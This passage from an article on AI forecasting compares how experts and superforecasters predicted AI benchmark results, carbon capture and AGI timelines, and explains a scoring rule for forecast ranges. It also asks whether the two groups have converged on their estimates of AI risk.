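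A standard way to score such a range is to penalize each end for its distance from the outcome. If the outcome is above the figure, the penalty is the distance times the figure's percentile, written as a fraction. If it is below, the penalty is the distance times one minus that fraction. Suppose the outcome is $25 million. The upper figure is $4 million too low, for a penalty of 0.75 × 4 = 3, and the lower figure is $12 million too low, for a penalty of 0.25 × 12 = 3. The total is 6. A range from $15 million to $29 million would score better, with a total penalty of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 (own calculations). Making every range very wide doesn't help, because the distances grow.

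Panellists have already underestimated one measure of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three, so the jump in ability was smaller than it looks.

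The 2022 tournament is better for comparing groups because 38 of its 172 questions have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
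| Level reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Level reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters' (own calculation). But all four resulted from the same general progress in language models, so the evidence in favor of the experts' forecasts is much weaker than that.

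Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts expected faster progress in climate technology too, which made them less accurate there. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts did better on AI more because they expected rapid change in general, and it happened in AI, than because they understood AI better. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

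Accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' reputation therefore doesn't support the sceptics' low estimates, and the superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks don't refute those estimates. A forecaster who misjudges when AI will win a mathematics medal can still be right that it won't kill everyone. The adversarial collaboration is consistent with this, since progress in many abilities was a weak crux.

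Expectations about benchmarks seem to be related to timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on a test of difficult mathematics. But Epoch AI notes that someone could expect human-level AI later for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

### Have the two sides converged?

Experts and superforecasters on the Institute's current panel mostly make similar near-term forecasts, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. Panellists can make similar forecasts for different reasons. For example, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. Some panellists attributed the building boom to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring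 companies much more revenue.

The two groups also forecast similar dates for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. That survey was the first to repeat one of the panel's original questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

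These results don't show that concerned and sceptical people have converged, because the panel compares experts with superforecasters, and many of the experts may be sceptics. Similar timelines would not imply similar estimates of risk either. The 22 participants in 2023 agreed about powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold. The Institute could test convergence directly by asking those 22 people for new estimates and what has changed their minds since.
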